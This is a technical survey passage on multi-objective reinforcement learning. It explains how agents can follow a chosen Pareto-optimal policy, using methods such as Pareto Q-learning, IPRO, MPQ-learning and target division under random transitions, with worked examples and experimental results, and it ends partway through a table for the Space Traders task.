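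Total returns can mislead when paths differ in length. Suppose one path gives a reward of (2,2) on each of three steps and another gives (1,1) on each of ten. The longer path appears to dominate because it totals (10,10) against (6,6), but it gives half as much reward per step. D'Almeida and Mossé add negative path length as an extra objective. The vectors become (6,6,−3) and (10,10,−10), and neither dominates the other, so the agent keeps both. The agent also caps path length and divides returns by length so that the user can compare them as rates. After finishing one path, it chooses another that brings its total closer to the desired trade-off.

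Uneven experience can have the same effect. The agent's estimates settle sooner for transitions it visits often, and these can appear to dominate rarely visited ones whose estimates are still too low. Averaging each action's immediate rewards separately from the estimates of what follows fixes this, as Van Moffaert and Nowé already did. The remaining problem is that an agent that doesn't recognise a loop counts only the rewards collected so far, so a path that ends can appear to dominate one that could keep yielding rewards forever. D'Almeida and Mossé detect loops by checking whether a path has returned to a point it already passed through, then pass the loop's return and length to the paths that lead into it.

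They tested these corrections by removing them one at a time in Deep Sea Treasure, a grid world in which a submarine trades the value of treasure against the time needed to reach it. To make the task endless, they sent the submarine back to the start each time it found treasure. Agents trained for 10,000 steps, and the results average 20 runs. The main measure was hypervolume, the size of the region that the discovered vectors dominate, bounded by a fixed reference point.

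Without loop detection, the version that learns stationary policies ended with a hypervolume near zero. Merging the reward and return estimates made learning less stable and significantly lowered the final result. Removing the length objective made no visible difference, but this is only weak evidence that the objective is unnecessary, because the game's time penalty already reflects length. The test was also narrow because only one return, 8.2 in treasure for three units of time, gave an optimal long-run average. An endless task with several optimal averages would be a harder test of how well the method covers a front.

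The experiment also included an agent that picked at random among the nondominated actions in each state. It often obtained dominated returns, while agents that followed a recorded path obtained their target returns. The random agent seemed to do well when its target was one of the quickest treasures, but only because it reached other treasures instead, which raised its average. Nonstationary policies recovered the whole front, while stationary policies recovered only its convex part. None of the corrections stops the table from growing, since it still needs an entry for every nondominated path, and the time to find the nondominated entries at a state grows with the square of their number.

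### Finding the front one policy at a time

A planner can avoid storing a set at every state by searching only for returns attainable from the start state. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond et al., 2025) does this with Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO). IPRO first maximises and minimises each objective separately to get a box that contains the whole front. It then repeatedly chooses a reference point in the box and runs a solver to find a policy that beats this point on every objective. If the solver finds one, IPRO rules out everything that the new return dominates. It also rules out everything better than that return on every objective, since the solver would otherwise have found it. If the solver finds nothing, IPRO rules out the region above the reference point.

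Suppose the dam's deterministic policies have returns A = (3,1), A− = (2,1), B = (1,3) and a compromise, (1.8, 1.8). Maximising each objective separately finds A and B, which limits the search to the box from (1,1) to (3,3). The solver then returns the compromise, the only return better than (1,1) on both objectives. This leaves two reference points, (1.8, 1) and (1, 1.8), and no policy is better than either of them on both objectives. The search therefore ends with the complete front of A, B and the compromise, which maximising a weighted sum would miss.

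IPRO also reports how far any undiscovered vector could be from the nearest one it has found, so the user can stop once this gap is small enough. If each objective's range is ten times the tolerated gap, the search needs at most 10² − 9² = 19 queries for two objectives, but up to 10⁴ − 9⁴ = 3,439 for four. A solver can answer each query in polynomial time for randomised policies in a known, finite process, but the problem is NP-hard for deterministic policies with memory. For these, Röpke and colleagues use neural networks, which may miss a policy that exists. When a later result exposes such an error, IPRO repeats the affected steps.

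In Deep Sea Treasure, two of the three versions of IPRO that Röpke and colleagues tested found every Pareto-optimal return, while two methods based on weighted sums missed some by an average of 5.2 and 28.6. The weighted-sum methods did slightly better in Minecart, a mining task designed to have a convex front, with a gap of 0.42 against 0.54 for the best version of IPRO. The choice of solver mattered a great deal in a task with four objectives, where IPRO's gap was 2.84 with the best solver and 15.02 with the worst. The best competing method had a gap of 8.5. Röpke and colleagues estimated the true front by pooling what all the methods found, so these gaps don't count returns that every method missed. IPRO also tended to need more experience than methods that learn many policies at once.

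### Values without instructions

IPRO learns a policy for each vector it finds, so a user who selects a vector can run that policy, but White's update produces only sets of values. Suppose the dam operator selects (3,2) from the spring front in the worked example. This vector is in the set for generating, so the operator generates. The stored set for the next step contains (8,0) and (4,8) if the summer is wet, and (4,0) and (0,4) if it is dry. The operator can't tell from these sets that (3,2) was computed from (4,8) and (4,0).

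An operator who looks only at the summer sets might choose (8,0) in a wet summer and (0,4) in a dry one. Each is nondominated in its own state, but the policy returns (3,1), which the chosen vector, (3,2), dominates. To obtain (3,2), the agent has to store which continuations produced it or work them out as it acts. Van Moffaert and Nowé's Pareto Q-learning works them out by subtracting rewards from the target, while d'Almeida and Mossé store labelled links between successive actions.

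## Following a chosen policy when transitions are deterministic

After a user selects a vector from the front, the agent still has to find the actions that produce it. Roijers, Röpke and colleagues (2021) remark in *On Following Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Planning and Reinforcement Learning* that many papers only compute the vectors. Van Moffaert and Nowé stated the problem for learning agents in 2014, in the paper that introduced Pareto Q-learning. Their agent subtracts rewards from the target vector, which is enough when transitions are deterministic.

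### Learning a set of vectors for each action

Pareto Q-learning extends Q-learning, a standard method for a single objective. For every action a in every state s, Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the return from taking a and then acting optimally. Whenever the agent takes a in s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, it moves Q(s,a) part of the way towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′). The agent doesn't need to know the rewards or transitions in advance.

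With several objectives, each action has a set of vectors, one for every nondominated way of continuing. Before the agent can move an old vector part of the way towards a new one, it has to know which new vector describes the same policy. Pairing every old vector with every new one soon mixes returns from different policies. Ruiz-Montiel, Mandow and Pérez-de-la-Cruz give an example with only two policies in *PQ-learning*, a 2013 paper in Spanish. After eight episodes, the first action has four vectors, including (−2.75, 1.75), an average of the two policies' returns that neither policy obtains.

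Van Moffaert and Nowé rejected the obvious remedy of giving matching vectors the same label, because the sets keep changing during learning. If the agent tries a new action in s′, vectors can appear there that have no match in the set for (s,a). A vector in s′ can also become dominated as the estimates improve, and then the matching vector for (s,a) can no longer be updated from it. Early on, the same vector may drop out and return several times, and the agent would have to relearn the matching estimate each time.

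Their agent avoids matching by storing two things separately: R(s,a), the average immediate reward, and F(s,a), the set of nondominated returns available from the next state. After taking a in s for the nth time, it makes two updates:

F(s,a) ← ND( ∪ₐ′ Q(s′,a′) )

R(s,a) ← R(s,a) + [ r − R(s,a) ] / n

The first update replaces the old set with the current one, so no vector needs a partner. The second keeps a running average of the rewards. The agent combines the two parts only when it needs the full returns:

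Q(s,a) = R(s,a) ⊕ γF(s,a)

This is the set-valued Bellman equation for an action with one next state. Van Moffaert and Nowé give no formal proof that the estimates converge, but they argue that White's repeated updates converge and that a running average obviously does. They designed the method for tasks that end and have a finite number of Pareto-optimal policies.

### A dominated path on a grid

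The agent can't work out how to act from these sets if it consults them one state at a time. In Van Moffaert and Nowé's grid example, three Pareto-optimal paths cross an eight-by-eight grid from a start to a goal. The dominated path follows part of one and then part of another. Similarly, the dam operator who generates power in spring and irrigates in summer starts with one nondominated policy and finishes with another.

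The agent may still choose at random among incomparable actions while it explores. Once a user has picked a trade-off, Van Moffaert and Nowé require the agent to choose actions consistently, so that its expected return equals the vector the user picked.

### Tracking the target

They explain the tracking algorithm with a small example that has no discounting. In the first state, s₀, the agent has one action, a, which leads to s₁. There it can take b, c or d, each of which ends the episode. After learning, the agent has stored an average immediate reward of (0.2, 0) for a. It has also stored three returns available afterwards, each of which is the reward of one action in s₁:

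| Return available after a | Action in s₁ that gives it | Total from s₀ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5) | b | (1.1, 0.5) |
| (2.0, 0.4) | c | (2.2, 0.4) |
| (0, 0.6) | d | (0.2, 0.6) |

Suppose the user selects (2.2, 0.4). The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Set the target to (2.2, 0.4).
2. For each action in the current state, add its average immediate reward to γ times each vector in its future set. At s₀ this gives the three totals in the last column.
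3. Take the action whose total equals the target. Here that is a, and the match comes from the future vector (2.0, 0.4).
4. Make that future vector the new target. This has the same effect as subtracting the immediate reward: (2.2, 0.4) − (0.2, 0) = (2.0, 0.4).
5. Repeat in the next state until the episode ends. At s₁ only c offers (2.0, 0.4), so the agent takes c and finishes with (2.2, 0.4).

The future sets of b, c and d are empty, so a program that followed step 2 of the pseudocode literally would have nothing to compare with the target at s₁. The program must treat the end of an episode as a future return of (0,0).

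None of b, c and d dominates another, so an agent without a target could take any of them. In this example it would still obtain a nondominated total, though perhaps not the one the user wanted. In the seasonal example, it could obtain a dominated one. If the user selects (5,0), the operator generates in spring for (2,0), and the remaining target is (3,0). In summer, only generating gives (3,0). Irrigating would bring the total to (2,1), which (3,1) dominates. Since (2,1) isn't in the spring set, the user can't select it, and an agent that tracks a vector from that set never obtains it.

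Once learning is complete, a match always exists, because the agent computed each total by adding an immediate reward to a discounted vector from one of the next state's actions. Following the matches therefore retraces the calculation, and the rewards add up to the target. If two actions match, the agent can take either. The one-way principle ensures that the necessary vectors are still stored.

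The target also serves as the agent's memory. Two runs can reach the same state with different amounts still to collect, and the agent may act differently in each. It doesn't have to store its history, because the remaining target reflects what its earlier choices ruled out.

### Discounting and imperfect estimates

With discounting, the agent subtracts the immediate reward and then divides by γ:

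next target = [ target − R(s,a) ] / γ

The division is necessary because the next state's returns are discounted from that state onwards, while the old target discounted them from one step earlier. In the process with one state, rewards of (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1), and γ = 0.9, alternating between the first two actions, starting with (3,0), returns about (15.8, 14.2). After the agent collects (3,0), the remainder is (12.8, 14.2), and dividing by 0.9 gives a new target of (14.2, 15.8). To meet it, the agent must collect (0,3) next, after which the target returns to (15.8, 14.2). Since the state never changes, the agent chooses between the two actions using only the target.

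Exact matches are rare while the agent is still learning, so Van Moffaert and Nowé have it choose the action whose total has the smallest Manhattan distance from the target. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences across all objectives. If the agent's estimate for c were (1.9, 0.4) instead of (2.0, 0.4), the distance would be 0.1 for c and 1.2 for b, so the agent would still choose c.

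This works as long as the errors are small compared with the gaps between vectors. If two policies have similar returns, a small error can make the wrong one look nearest. The agent then switches policies partway through, which tracking was supposed to prevent. Software that implements the algorithm has to set a limit for the same reason. In MORL-Baselines, a library of multi-objective algorithms, the tracking function for *Pareto Q-Learning* takes a return vector and a tolerance, which defaults to 0.001.

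### Experiments with Pareto Q-learning

Van Moffaert and Nowé tested whether the agent could learn the front and then obtain the returns it had learned. They averaged all results over 50 runs. During training the agent explored at random with a probability that shrank over time, and otherwise chose the action that one of three rules favoured:

- The hypervolume rule prefers the action whose set of vectors has the largest hypervolume.
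- The cardinality rule prefers the action that contributes the most vectors to the state's nondominated set.
- The Pareto rule picks at random among the actions that contribute at least one.

In the test, the agent tracked every nondominated vector in the start state's set, and the researchers measured the hypervolume of its returns.

The first task, the Pyramid, has random transitions. The agent starts in the corner of a grid and can move in four directions. Its chosen move succeeds with probability 0.95; otherwise, the agent moves to a random neighbouring square. Each ordinary step reduces both objectives by about one unit, and the final reward consists of the two coordinates of the square where the agent finishes. The resulting front is a straight line.

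All three rules came close to the full hypervolume, and so did the tracked returns. After about 100 iterations the Pareto rule moved slightly ahead, because the other two kept ranking incomparable vectors and stopped updating some of them. Van Moffaert and Nowé also followed one vector 100 times, and the average return approached that target. This second check is more informative, because a high hypervolume doesn't prove that the agent obtained the vectors it was tracking. On a straight front, a policy that drifts between several targets can still have an average return on the line.

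The second task, the Pressurized Bountiful Sea Treasure, has deterministic transitions and three objectives. A submarine searches a 10 by 11 grid for ten treasures, and more distant treasures are worth more. It tries to maximise treasure and minimise time and water pressure, which increases with depth. To reach a treasure optimally, it has to take a shortest route and stay at the surface as long as possible before diving. There are ten such routes, one for each treasure. The three exploration rules performed almost identically, and the hypervolume of the tracked returns closely matched that of the learned vectors.

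Choosing a nondominated action at every step can easily produce a dominated policy in this task. A submarine may dive towards a nearby treasure and then, partway down, turn towards a more valuable one further away. Continuing and turning can both be nondominated from that depth. But if the submarine turns, it reaches the distant treasure in the same time as one that stayed at the surface longer, and is exposed to more pressure.

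The third task was the original Deep Sea Treasure, with only time and treasure as objectives. Its front has ten vectors and is non-convex. Van Moffaert and Nowé compared Pareto Q-learning with methods that learn one policy per run, and ran each of those methods ten times. The weighted-sum method used ten evenly spaced weights between 0 and 1. From about iteration 200 it found only the two extreme policies, (−1, 1) and (−19, 124), where the first number is minus the number of moves, and it ended with a hypervolume of 768. A method that minimises the largest weighted distance from an ideal point did better, with 957, although it is not guaranteed to converge to a Pareto-optimal policy.

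Pareto Q-learning was slower than these methods at first, since it had no weights to direct each run towards a particular part of the front. By the end it had overtaken them, whichever of the three exploration rules it used. Only the version with the Pareto rule obtained all ten returns, though it had started as the worst of the three.

These experiments show that an agent can obtain the vectors it has learned, but none tested an agent that ignored the target and chose any nondominated action. The 2026 experiment by d'Almeida and Mossé, described earlier, added that comparison.

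### Storing links between vectors

An agent can also remember its policy by storing a link from each vector to the one that should follow it. PQ-learning did this in 2013, a year before Pareto Q-learning. It attaches numbered "seals" to vectors, and after each action the agent looks for the vector in the next state whose seal matches.

The same researchers introduced a successor, MPQ-learning, in *A Temporal Difference Method for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ruiz-Montiel, Mandow and Pérez-de-la-Cruz, 2017). It gives every estimated vector a set of index pairs (s′, i), each pointing to the ith vector in the set for state s′. Suppose the user selects a vector whose index is (s₁, 2). The agent takes the corresponding action, arrives in s₁ and looks up vector 2 there. It then takes that vector's action and uses the vector's own index to find the next one. Because the agent follows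 indices instead of comparing returns, it can't confuse two policies with similar values.

Van Moffaert and Nowé's objection to labels is still partly valid. In the worked example for MPQ-learning, a state offers two actions with rewards of (1000, 2000) and (2000, 1000), and all estimates start at (0, 0). The agent tries the first action and moves its estimate a tenth of the way, to (100, 200). This dominates the second action's (0, 0), so MPQ-learning deletes the preceding state's link to the second action. Later the agent tries the second action, whose estimate rises to (200, 100) and becomes nondominated again. MPQ-learning then has to create a new link and start its estimate from zero, so the agent loses some of what it had learned.

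A link can also be missing when the agent tries to carry out the policy. Ruiz-Montiel and colleagues treat this as a sign that learning isn't finished, and let the agent select again from the current state's nondominated vectors. The agent can then continue, but this is another stepwise choice that doesn't account for the rewards already collected, so the total can be dominated.

Ruiz-Montiel and colleagues compared MPQ-learning with a procedure that repeatedly runs ordinary Q-learning with different weights, using 100 agents for each method. In the original Deep Sea Treasure, MPQ-learning needed an average of 1.26 million steps to learn all ten returns, while the weighted procedure needed 1.07 million to learn the two it could find. In a version with a convex front, where both methods can find all ten, MPQ-learning took 6.3 million steps and the weighted procedure took 15.6 million. So keeping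 the whole front doesn't necessarily take more experience than learning policies one at a time. They left tests with random transitions to future work.

Loops cause another problem with the links. Suppose an action takes time and returns the agent to the same state. MPQ-learning may create an estimate for looping once, another for looping twice, and so on, each linked to the one before. When looping once turns out to be dominated, the algorithm deletes the estimate for looping twice, which was linked to it. The estimates for longer loops remain, although they depend on the deleted one. In 2018, Mandow and Pérez-de-la-Cruz proposed a fix in *Pruning Dominated Policies in Multiobjective Pareto Q-learning*. Their version keeps the dominated estimate but suspends it, along with everything linked to it, so that none of them can generate new estimates. In the largest of their treasure tasks, this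 reduced the average training time from about 50,000 steps to 18,400. But it used more memory, as the average peak number of stored estimates rose from about 7,800 to 30,700.

### Colour labels and the policy tracking table

D'Almeida and Mossé extended these links to tasks that never end. They use a grid to show why a label is needed. Moving right from the first square can lead to a return of either (4,1) or (1,4), and in the second square the agent can move right or down. If it is trying to obtain (4,1) but remembers only its current position, it can't tell which move to make, because both policies begin with the same action in the same state.

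Their agent stores that first move twice, as a red entry with the return (4,1) and a dark blue entry with the return (1,4). A separate policy tracking table maps the current state, action and colour, together with the next state, to the next action and its colour. For the red entry, it gives "right, orange" in the second square. The orange entry then leads to "down, yellow" in the third. To get (4,1), the agent starts with the red entry and looks up each later move, so it doesn't have to choose between the two policies again.

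Subtracting rewards would also resolve this case. For example, if the first move brought no reward and there were no discounting, the target in the second square would still be (4,1), and the agent would look for an action offering that return. D'Almeida and Mossé note that their framework is compatible with Pareto Q-learning's approach. Colours add a record of the path that doesn't depend on accurate arithmetic. They also remove the need to count steps. In another example, a path passes through one square three times and leaves it downwards, then to the right, then upwards. Each visit has its own entry, so the agent can tell which way to go.

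The agent still has to maintain the table as its estimates change. When part of a path becomes dominated, the nonstationary version deletes the affected entries, and the earlier part of the path is updated only through further experience. The stationary version immediately reconnects the earlier part to the path that dominates the old one. In the Deep Sea Treasure experiment, fewer paths ended before their recorded length with reconnection.

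In the worst case, the tracking table needs an entry for every combination of state, action, colour and next state. With deterministic transitions, each action in a given state leads to only one next state, so the tracking table needs no more entries than the table of returns. With random transitions, MPQ-learning can store a separate link for each possible next state, whereas subtracting the reward leaves a single average to divide among those states.

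## Following a chosen policy when transitions are random

An agent can also produce a dominated policy without having turned down a better option earlier. Roijers and colleagues give an example in their 2021 paper on following Pareto-optimal policies. The agent starts with only one action, which gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a left state or a right state. On the left, the agent can finish with (10,0) or (4,4), and on the right, with (0,10) or (4,4). There is no discounting, so each policy's expected vector return is the average of its two outcomes.

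| Choice on the left | Choice on the right | Expected vector return | Status from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10,0) | (0,10) | (5,5) | nondominated |
| (10,0) | (4,4) | (7,2) | nondominated |
| (4,4) | (0,10) | (2,7) | nondominated |
| (4,4) | (4,4) | (4,4) | dominated by (5,5) |

In both the left and right states, neither option dominates the other. Stepwise choice therefore permits (4,4) in both states, although that policy averages one unit less on each objective than the policy that returns (5,5). In the two-step tree, the agent lost a unit of power because it had passed up A. Here it hasn't passed up any option, and it can still take the better policy's action in whichever state it reaches. The loss comes from combining the choices for the two states, though the agent makes only one of them on any run.

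Remembering the past was enough with deterministic transitions, but it doesn't help here. One nondominated policy, which returns (2,7), takes (4,4) on the left and (0,10) on the right. Another, which returns (7,2), takes (10,0) on the left and (4,4) on the right. Taking (4,4) is therefore consistent with a nondominated policy in each state, but an agent that takes it in both states follows neither policy.

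The loss is not visible in any single run, since neither (10,0) nor (0,10) dominates (4,4). The policy is dominated only in expectation, and whether that makes it irrational is a separate question. Fixed weights would again prevent the loss, because no single weighting makes (4,4) a best choice on both sides. With weight w on the first objective, (4,4) is a best choice on the left only if w is at most 0.4, and on the right only if w is at least 0.6.

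### Why one target is not enough

Suppose the user selects (5,5) and the agent tracks it by subtracting rewards from it, as in Pareto Q-learning. The first action gives no reward, so the target is still (5,5) when the agent reaches the left or right state. Neither state offers (5,5), and in both the nearest option is (4,4), at a Manhattan distance of 2, compared with 10 for the alternative. The agent therefore always takes (4,4) and follows the one dominated policy, even though its estimates are perfect and its target was nondominated.

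The mistake is to treat an average over both states as the amount to collect in each. The average equals the amount to collect when transitions are deterministic, because there is only one next state. When transitions are random, the agent has to split the target into a separate vector for each possible next state. Here it needs (10,0) on the left and (0,10) on the right, neither of which is close to (5,5).

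Van Moffaert and Nowé's agent came close to its target in the Pyramid despite random transitions, because moves rarely fail there. One next state therefore accounts for most of the average, and a target that isn't split among the next states is nearly right.

### Dividing the target

Let V be the target in state s, and let a be the action whose set contains it. The vectors for the next states have to satisfy the Bellman equation:

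V = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Here v(s′) is the vector that the agent will pursue if the next state turns out to be s′. Rearranging gives N, the part of the target that the next states must supply on average:

N = [ V − R(s,a) ] / γ

The agent then picks one stored vector for each possible next state so as to minimise

‖ N − Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) ‖

which is the distance between N and the average that the chosen vectors would produce. The minimum may not be exactly zero, because planning and learning algorithms usually store approximate vectors. Once the agent sees which state it has reached, the vector for that state becomes its new target, and after the next action it has to divide again.

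The agent can't choose these vectors one at a time, because the best choice for one state depends on the choices for the others. In the example, (10,0) is right for the left-hand state only if the agent would take (0,10) in the right-hand state. Let A be the number of actions, P the largest number of vectors stored for any action in any state, and X the largest number of states that can follow an action. Each next state has up to AP vectors, and the agent must pick one for each of up to X states, so there are up to (AP)^X combinations.

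The example has A = 2, P = 1 and X = 2, which gives the four policies in the table. With two actions and ten vectors per action, there are 400 combinations for two next states, 160,000 for four and 25.6 billion for eight.

The agent also needs the transition probabilities. A planner has them from the start. Pareto Q-learning doesn't estimate them, but Roijers and colleagues note that it could easily learn them alongside the rewards.

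### Subtracting expected rewards

The equation for N uses the expected reward R(s,a), not the reward the agent received. Roijers and colleagues explain that the user chose an expected return, so every part of the calculation has to be an expectation.

A small example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose an action yields 8 units of power or none, with equal probability, so its expected reward is (4,0). The action always leads to the same state, where the agent can earn a final reward of (7,2), (4,4) or (0,5). The user selects (8,4), the expected reward plus (4,4).

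An agent that subtracts the expected reward always has (4,4) left to collect, so it takes (4,4) on every run and averages (8,4). An agent that subtracts the received reward has (0,4) left after a lucky run and takes the nearest option, (0,5). After an unlucky run it has (8,4) left and takes (7,2). Its totals are (8,5) and (7,2), so compensating for luck on each run lowers its average to (7.5, 3.5), which is worse than (8,4) on both objectives and therefore dominated.

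Compensating could still be right for a user who judges each run separately, like the commuter who pays a fine for every late arrival. Roijers and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Some later methods do subtract received rewards. In *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022) train a single neural network that takes the desired return as an input. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) applies this network to epidemic control, and the agent subtracts each reward from the desired return as it receives it. Röpke and colleagues say the method was designed for deterministic problems, where received and expected rewards are the same.

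### Local search against a trained network

Roijers and colleagues tested two ways of dividing the target. One is local search, which the agent runs after every action. It starts with a random vector for each next state, then changes one vector at a time and keeps any change that brings the average closer to N. It stops when no single change helps.

Local search can stop at the wrong answer, as the (5,5) example shows. If it starts with (4,4) for both states, changing either one moves the average to (7,2) or (2,7), both further from (5,5), so the search stops. Reaching (5,5) would require changing both at once. If it starts with (4,4) for only one state, the result depends on which state it tries to change first. Over all random starts, it finds the right division half the time.

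Roijers and colleagues therefore also tried two versions that repeat the search. Multi-start search restarts from a new random combination each time and keeps the best result. Iterated search randomly changes each vector in its current combination with probability 0.3 and searches again from there.

Their other method uses records from planning, when the correct division is available because the planner is combining vectors from the next states. In the earlier example of the dam in spring, the planner computed (3,2) from (4,8) for a wet summer and (4,0) for a dry one. Subtracting the immediate reward of (1,0) and dividing by γ = ½ gives N = (4,4). The planner can record that if the operator generates power in spring with N = (4,4), the next target is (4,8) in a wet summer and (4,0) in a dry one. Roijers and colleagues trained a small neural network with three hidden layers of 16, 8 and 4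 nodes on such records. The network takes N, the state, the action and the next state as inputs, and outputs a vector for the agent to pursue.

They compared the methods on two randomly generated problems with two objectives:

- The smaller problem has 10 states, 2 actions and 4 possible next states for each action. Planning produced 19,208 vectors in total.
- The larger problem has 20 states, 3 actions and 7 possible next states for each action. Planning produced 7,971 vectors.

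In each problem, they picked one nondominated vector at random from the start state's set and ran every method 200 times with that vector as the target. The error is how far the average return fell short of the target, on whichever objective the shortfall was larger. It is zero if the average was at least the target on both objectives. The average could exceed the target on both because the planner stopped early and slightly underestimated the returns. The repeated searches in the table used ten rounds.

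| Method | Error, 10 states | Seconds per run, 10 states | Error, 20 states | Seconds per run, 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.052 | 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.1 |
| Single local search | 0.231 | 5.7 | 0.404 | 4.2 |
| Multi-start search | 0 | 15.2 | 0.317 | 7.1 |
| Iterated search | 0 | 14.9 | 0.367 | 6.7 |

On the smaller problem, repeated search was more accurate than the network. With only five rounds, multi-start search had no error, while iterated search had an error of 0.093. On the larger problem, the network was far more accurate than even 25 rounds of search. The network was at least 40 times faster on both problems. (Roijers and colleagues write that it was 42 times faster on the smaller problem, but that figure matches the times they chart for the larger one, so they may have swapped the two sets of times.) These times exclude the planning and training that the network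 needs in advance.

Roijers and colleagues suggest that search did better on the smaller problem because its sets hold more vectors, so more combinations come close to the target. The number of next states probably matters too. The larger problem has fewer than half as many vectors, but the agent has to choose seven at a time instead of four. If every state had an average-sized set, the agent would face about 14 trillion combinations at each step of the smaller problem and about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ at each step of the larger one.

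The evidence covers only one target in each of two small problems, and in both the agent had a complete table of states and knew the rewards and probabilities exactly. Roijers and colleagues didn't test learned sets, or problems where the agent doesn't know how many states can follow an action. They also didn't include an agent that pursues the undivided target, so the results don't show how much dividing it helps. An error above zero doesn't prove that a policy is dominated, since the policy may fall short of the target on one objective and exceed it on the other.

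The network has its own weakness when two divisions produce the same average. Suppose both states offered (10,0), (0,10) and (4,4). The agent could obtain (5,5) by taking (10,0) on the left and (0,10) on the right, or the other way round. If the planner recorded both divisions, the network would have two conflicting targets for each state. Because it was trained to minimise squared error, its output would tend towards their average, (5,5), and the nearest available option is (4,4).

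### Storing the division

If the planner already knows the division, the agent could look it up instead of searching for or approximating it. Ruiz-Montiel and colleagues built MPQ-learning to do this, with a separate link for each possible next state. For (5,5), the links would lead to (10,0) on the left and (0,10) on the right.

These links are few compared with the number of combinations, so they take up little memory. One link per vector and next state comes to about 77,000 links for the smaller random problem and 56,000 for the larger. So the search during execution is hard mainly because the planner discarded information it had earlier.

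Storing links still leaves some problems. While learning, MPQ-learning keeps a vector for each combination of nondominated vectors from the next states, so its sets can still grow very quickly. In a task that never ends, a planner's links point to vectors from the previous update, so the planner must either keep the sets from every update or link to the closest vectors in the final sets, which reintroduces some error.

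The more recent policy tracking table doesn't store such divisions. D'Almeida and Mossé include the next state in each entry, but their nonstationary algorithm creates a new colour for every link it adds. Each coloured entry therefore describes one path through one next state, and its return is not an average over several next states. If a random transition takes the agent to a different state, the table has no continuation for that colour. Neither they nor Ruiz-Montiel and colleagues tested random transitions.

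### Dividing the target during planning

Since 2021, most work has divided the target value among possible next states during planning rather than execution, but doing this exactly is still hard. The clearest results are for a related problem, in which an agent maximises one total while keeping others within set limits. If a limit applies to the average over random outcomes, whether an action is allowed depends on how much the agent would add to that total under the other outcomes.

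McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, makes the division part of the action. The agent carries a demand, d, which is the expected return it still has to obtain. At each step it chooses an ordinary action together with a new demand d(s′) for every possible next state, and the choice is allowed only if

R(s,a) + Σ T(s′|s,a) d(s′) ≥ d

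When the agent reaches its next state, it adopts the demand it had set for that state. It never has to search during execution, because the planner has already worked out the best action and the demands for the possible next states for every combination of state and demand.

That paper handles a single constraint. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extends the method to several constraints, using budgets for costs instead of demands for returns. In the example, the agent would start with a demand of (5,5) and set demands of (10,0) for the left and (0,10) for the right, which average to (5,5).

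The planner still has to find these demands. McMahan shows that this is NP-hard even if each next state has only two possible demands, zero and some fixed amount, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Deciding which states should get the larger demand is then a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the best set of items that fits a limit.

McMahan's approximation goes through the next states one at a time and keeps only a running total, rounded to a grid. If two partial combinations round to the same total, the planner needs to keep only the better one. The same idea would shrink the search that Roijers and colleagues describe. Their larger problem has about 400 vectors for each of seven next states. With a grid of 100 by 100 totals, the search would take roughly 28 million steps instead of 1.6 × 10¹⁸. However, each next state adds a rounding error,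 and the grid grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

With a fixed number of constraints, the 2025 algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds a deterministic policy that does at least as well as the best policy within the budgets, but may exceed each budget by a small amount ε. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always stay within the budgets, because even finding a deterministic policy that meets two constraints is NP-hard.

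This applies to target vectors because Röpke and colleagues prove that an agent can find a Pareto-optimal policy by maximising the sum of the objectives while keeping each return at or above its value in a reference vector. The two results imply that a planner can come within ε of a chosen target on every objective in polynomial time, if the model is finite and known, the rewards aren't too large and the number of objectives is fixed. If the user accepts randomised policies, the planner can solve the constrained problem exactly with linear programming.

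Agents that must learn in large or unknown environments don't have these guarantees. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids the division by starting from preference weights instead of a target vector, but weighted sums can't select every nondominated deterministic policy. IPRO learns a separate policy for each return, so its agent doesn't have to divide a target vector during execution, but the difficulty reappears in training.

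One version of IPRO uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return of each action. To evaluate an action correctly, the agent would have to add the expected return to the average reward collected so far across all runs. Röpke and colleagues consider that average impractical to compute, so they use the reward from the current run, which means the agent scores each branch separately. In the (5,5) example, their scoring function, which mainly rewards the weaker objective, would favour (4,4) in both states.

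This version did worst of the three in Minecart, the only test task with random transitions. Its gap from the estimated front was 1.11, about twice that of the best version. Röpke and colleagues suggest that its improvised design may be the cause. Minecart's front is convex by design, so none of their experiments combined random transitions with a non-convex front, which is where an agent most needs to divide its target.

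## Applying one fixed selection rule at every state

An agent that divides a target among possible next states has to carry the result from one state to the next. A fixed rule for choosing among nondominated actions would be simpler. Weighting the objectives by fixed amounts is one such rule, and it avoids dominated policies, but it can't select every nondominated policy. Many users would rather set a threshold for one objective and maximize the other once the threshold is met. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a small task in which an agent that applies a threshold at every state ends up with a dominated policy.

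### Space Traders

In this task, called Space Traders, a trader flies to another planet to deliver a shipment, then flies home with the payment. On each leg the trader can take a slow but safe indirect route, a direct route where pirates may end the trip, or a teleporter that takes no time but fails more often. The first objective is 1 if the trader gets home and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of success. The second is minus the time taken. Neither objective is discounted.

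| Leg | Route | Chance of success | Time if it succeeds | Time if it fails | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outward | Indirect | 1 | 12 | – | (0, −12) |
| Outward | Direct | 0.9 | 6 | 1 | (0, −5.5) |
| Outward | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Return | Indirect | 1 | 10 | – | (1, −10) |
| Return | Direct | 0.9 | 8 | 7 | (0.9, −7.9) |
| Return | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | (0.85, 0) |

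There are nine deterministic policies. In the next table, DI means flying out directly and returning indirectly, and the other names follow the same pattern.

| Policy | Expected vector return | Status from the start |
|---|---|---|
| II | (1, −22) | nondominated |
| ID | (0.9, −19.9) | dominated by DI |
| IT | (0.85, −12) | dominated by TI |
| DI | (0.9, −14.5) | nondominated |
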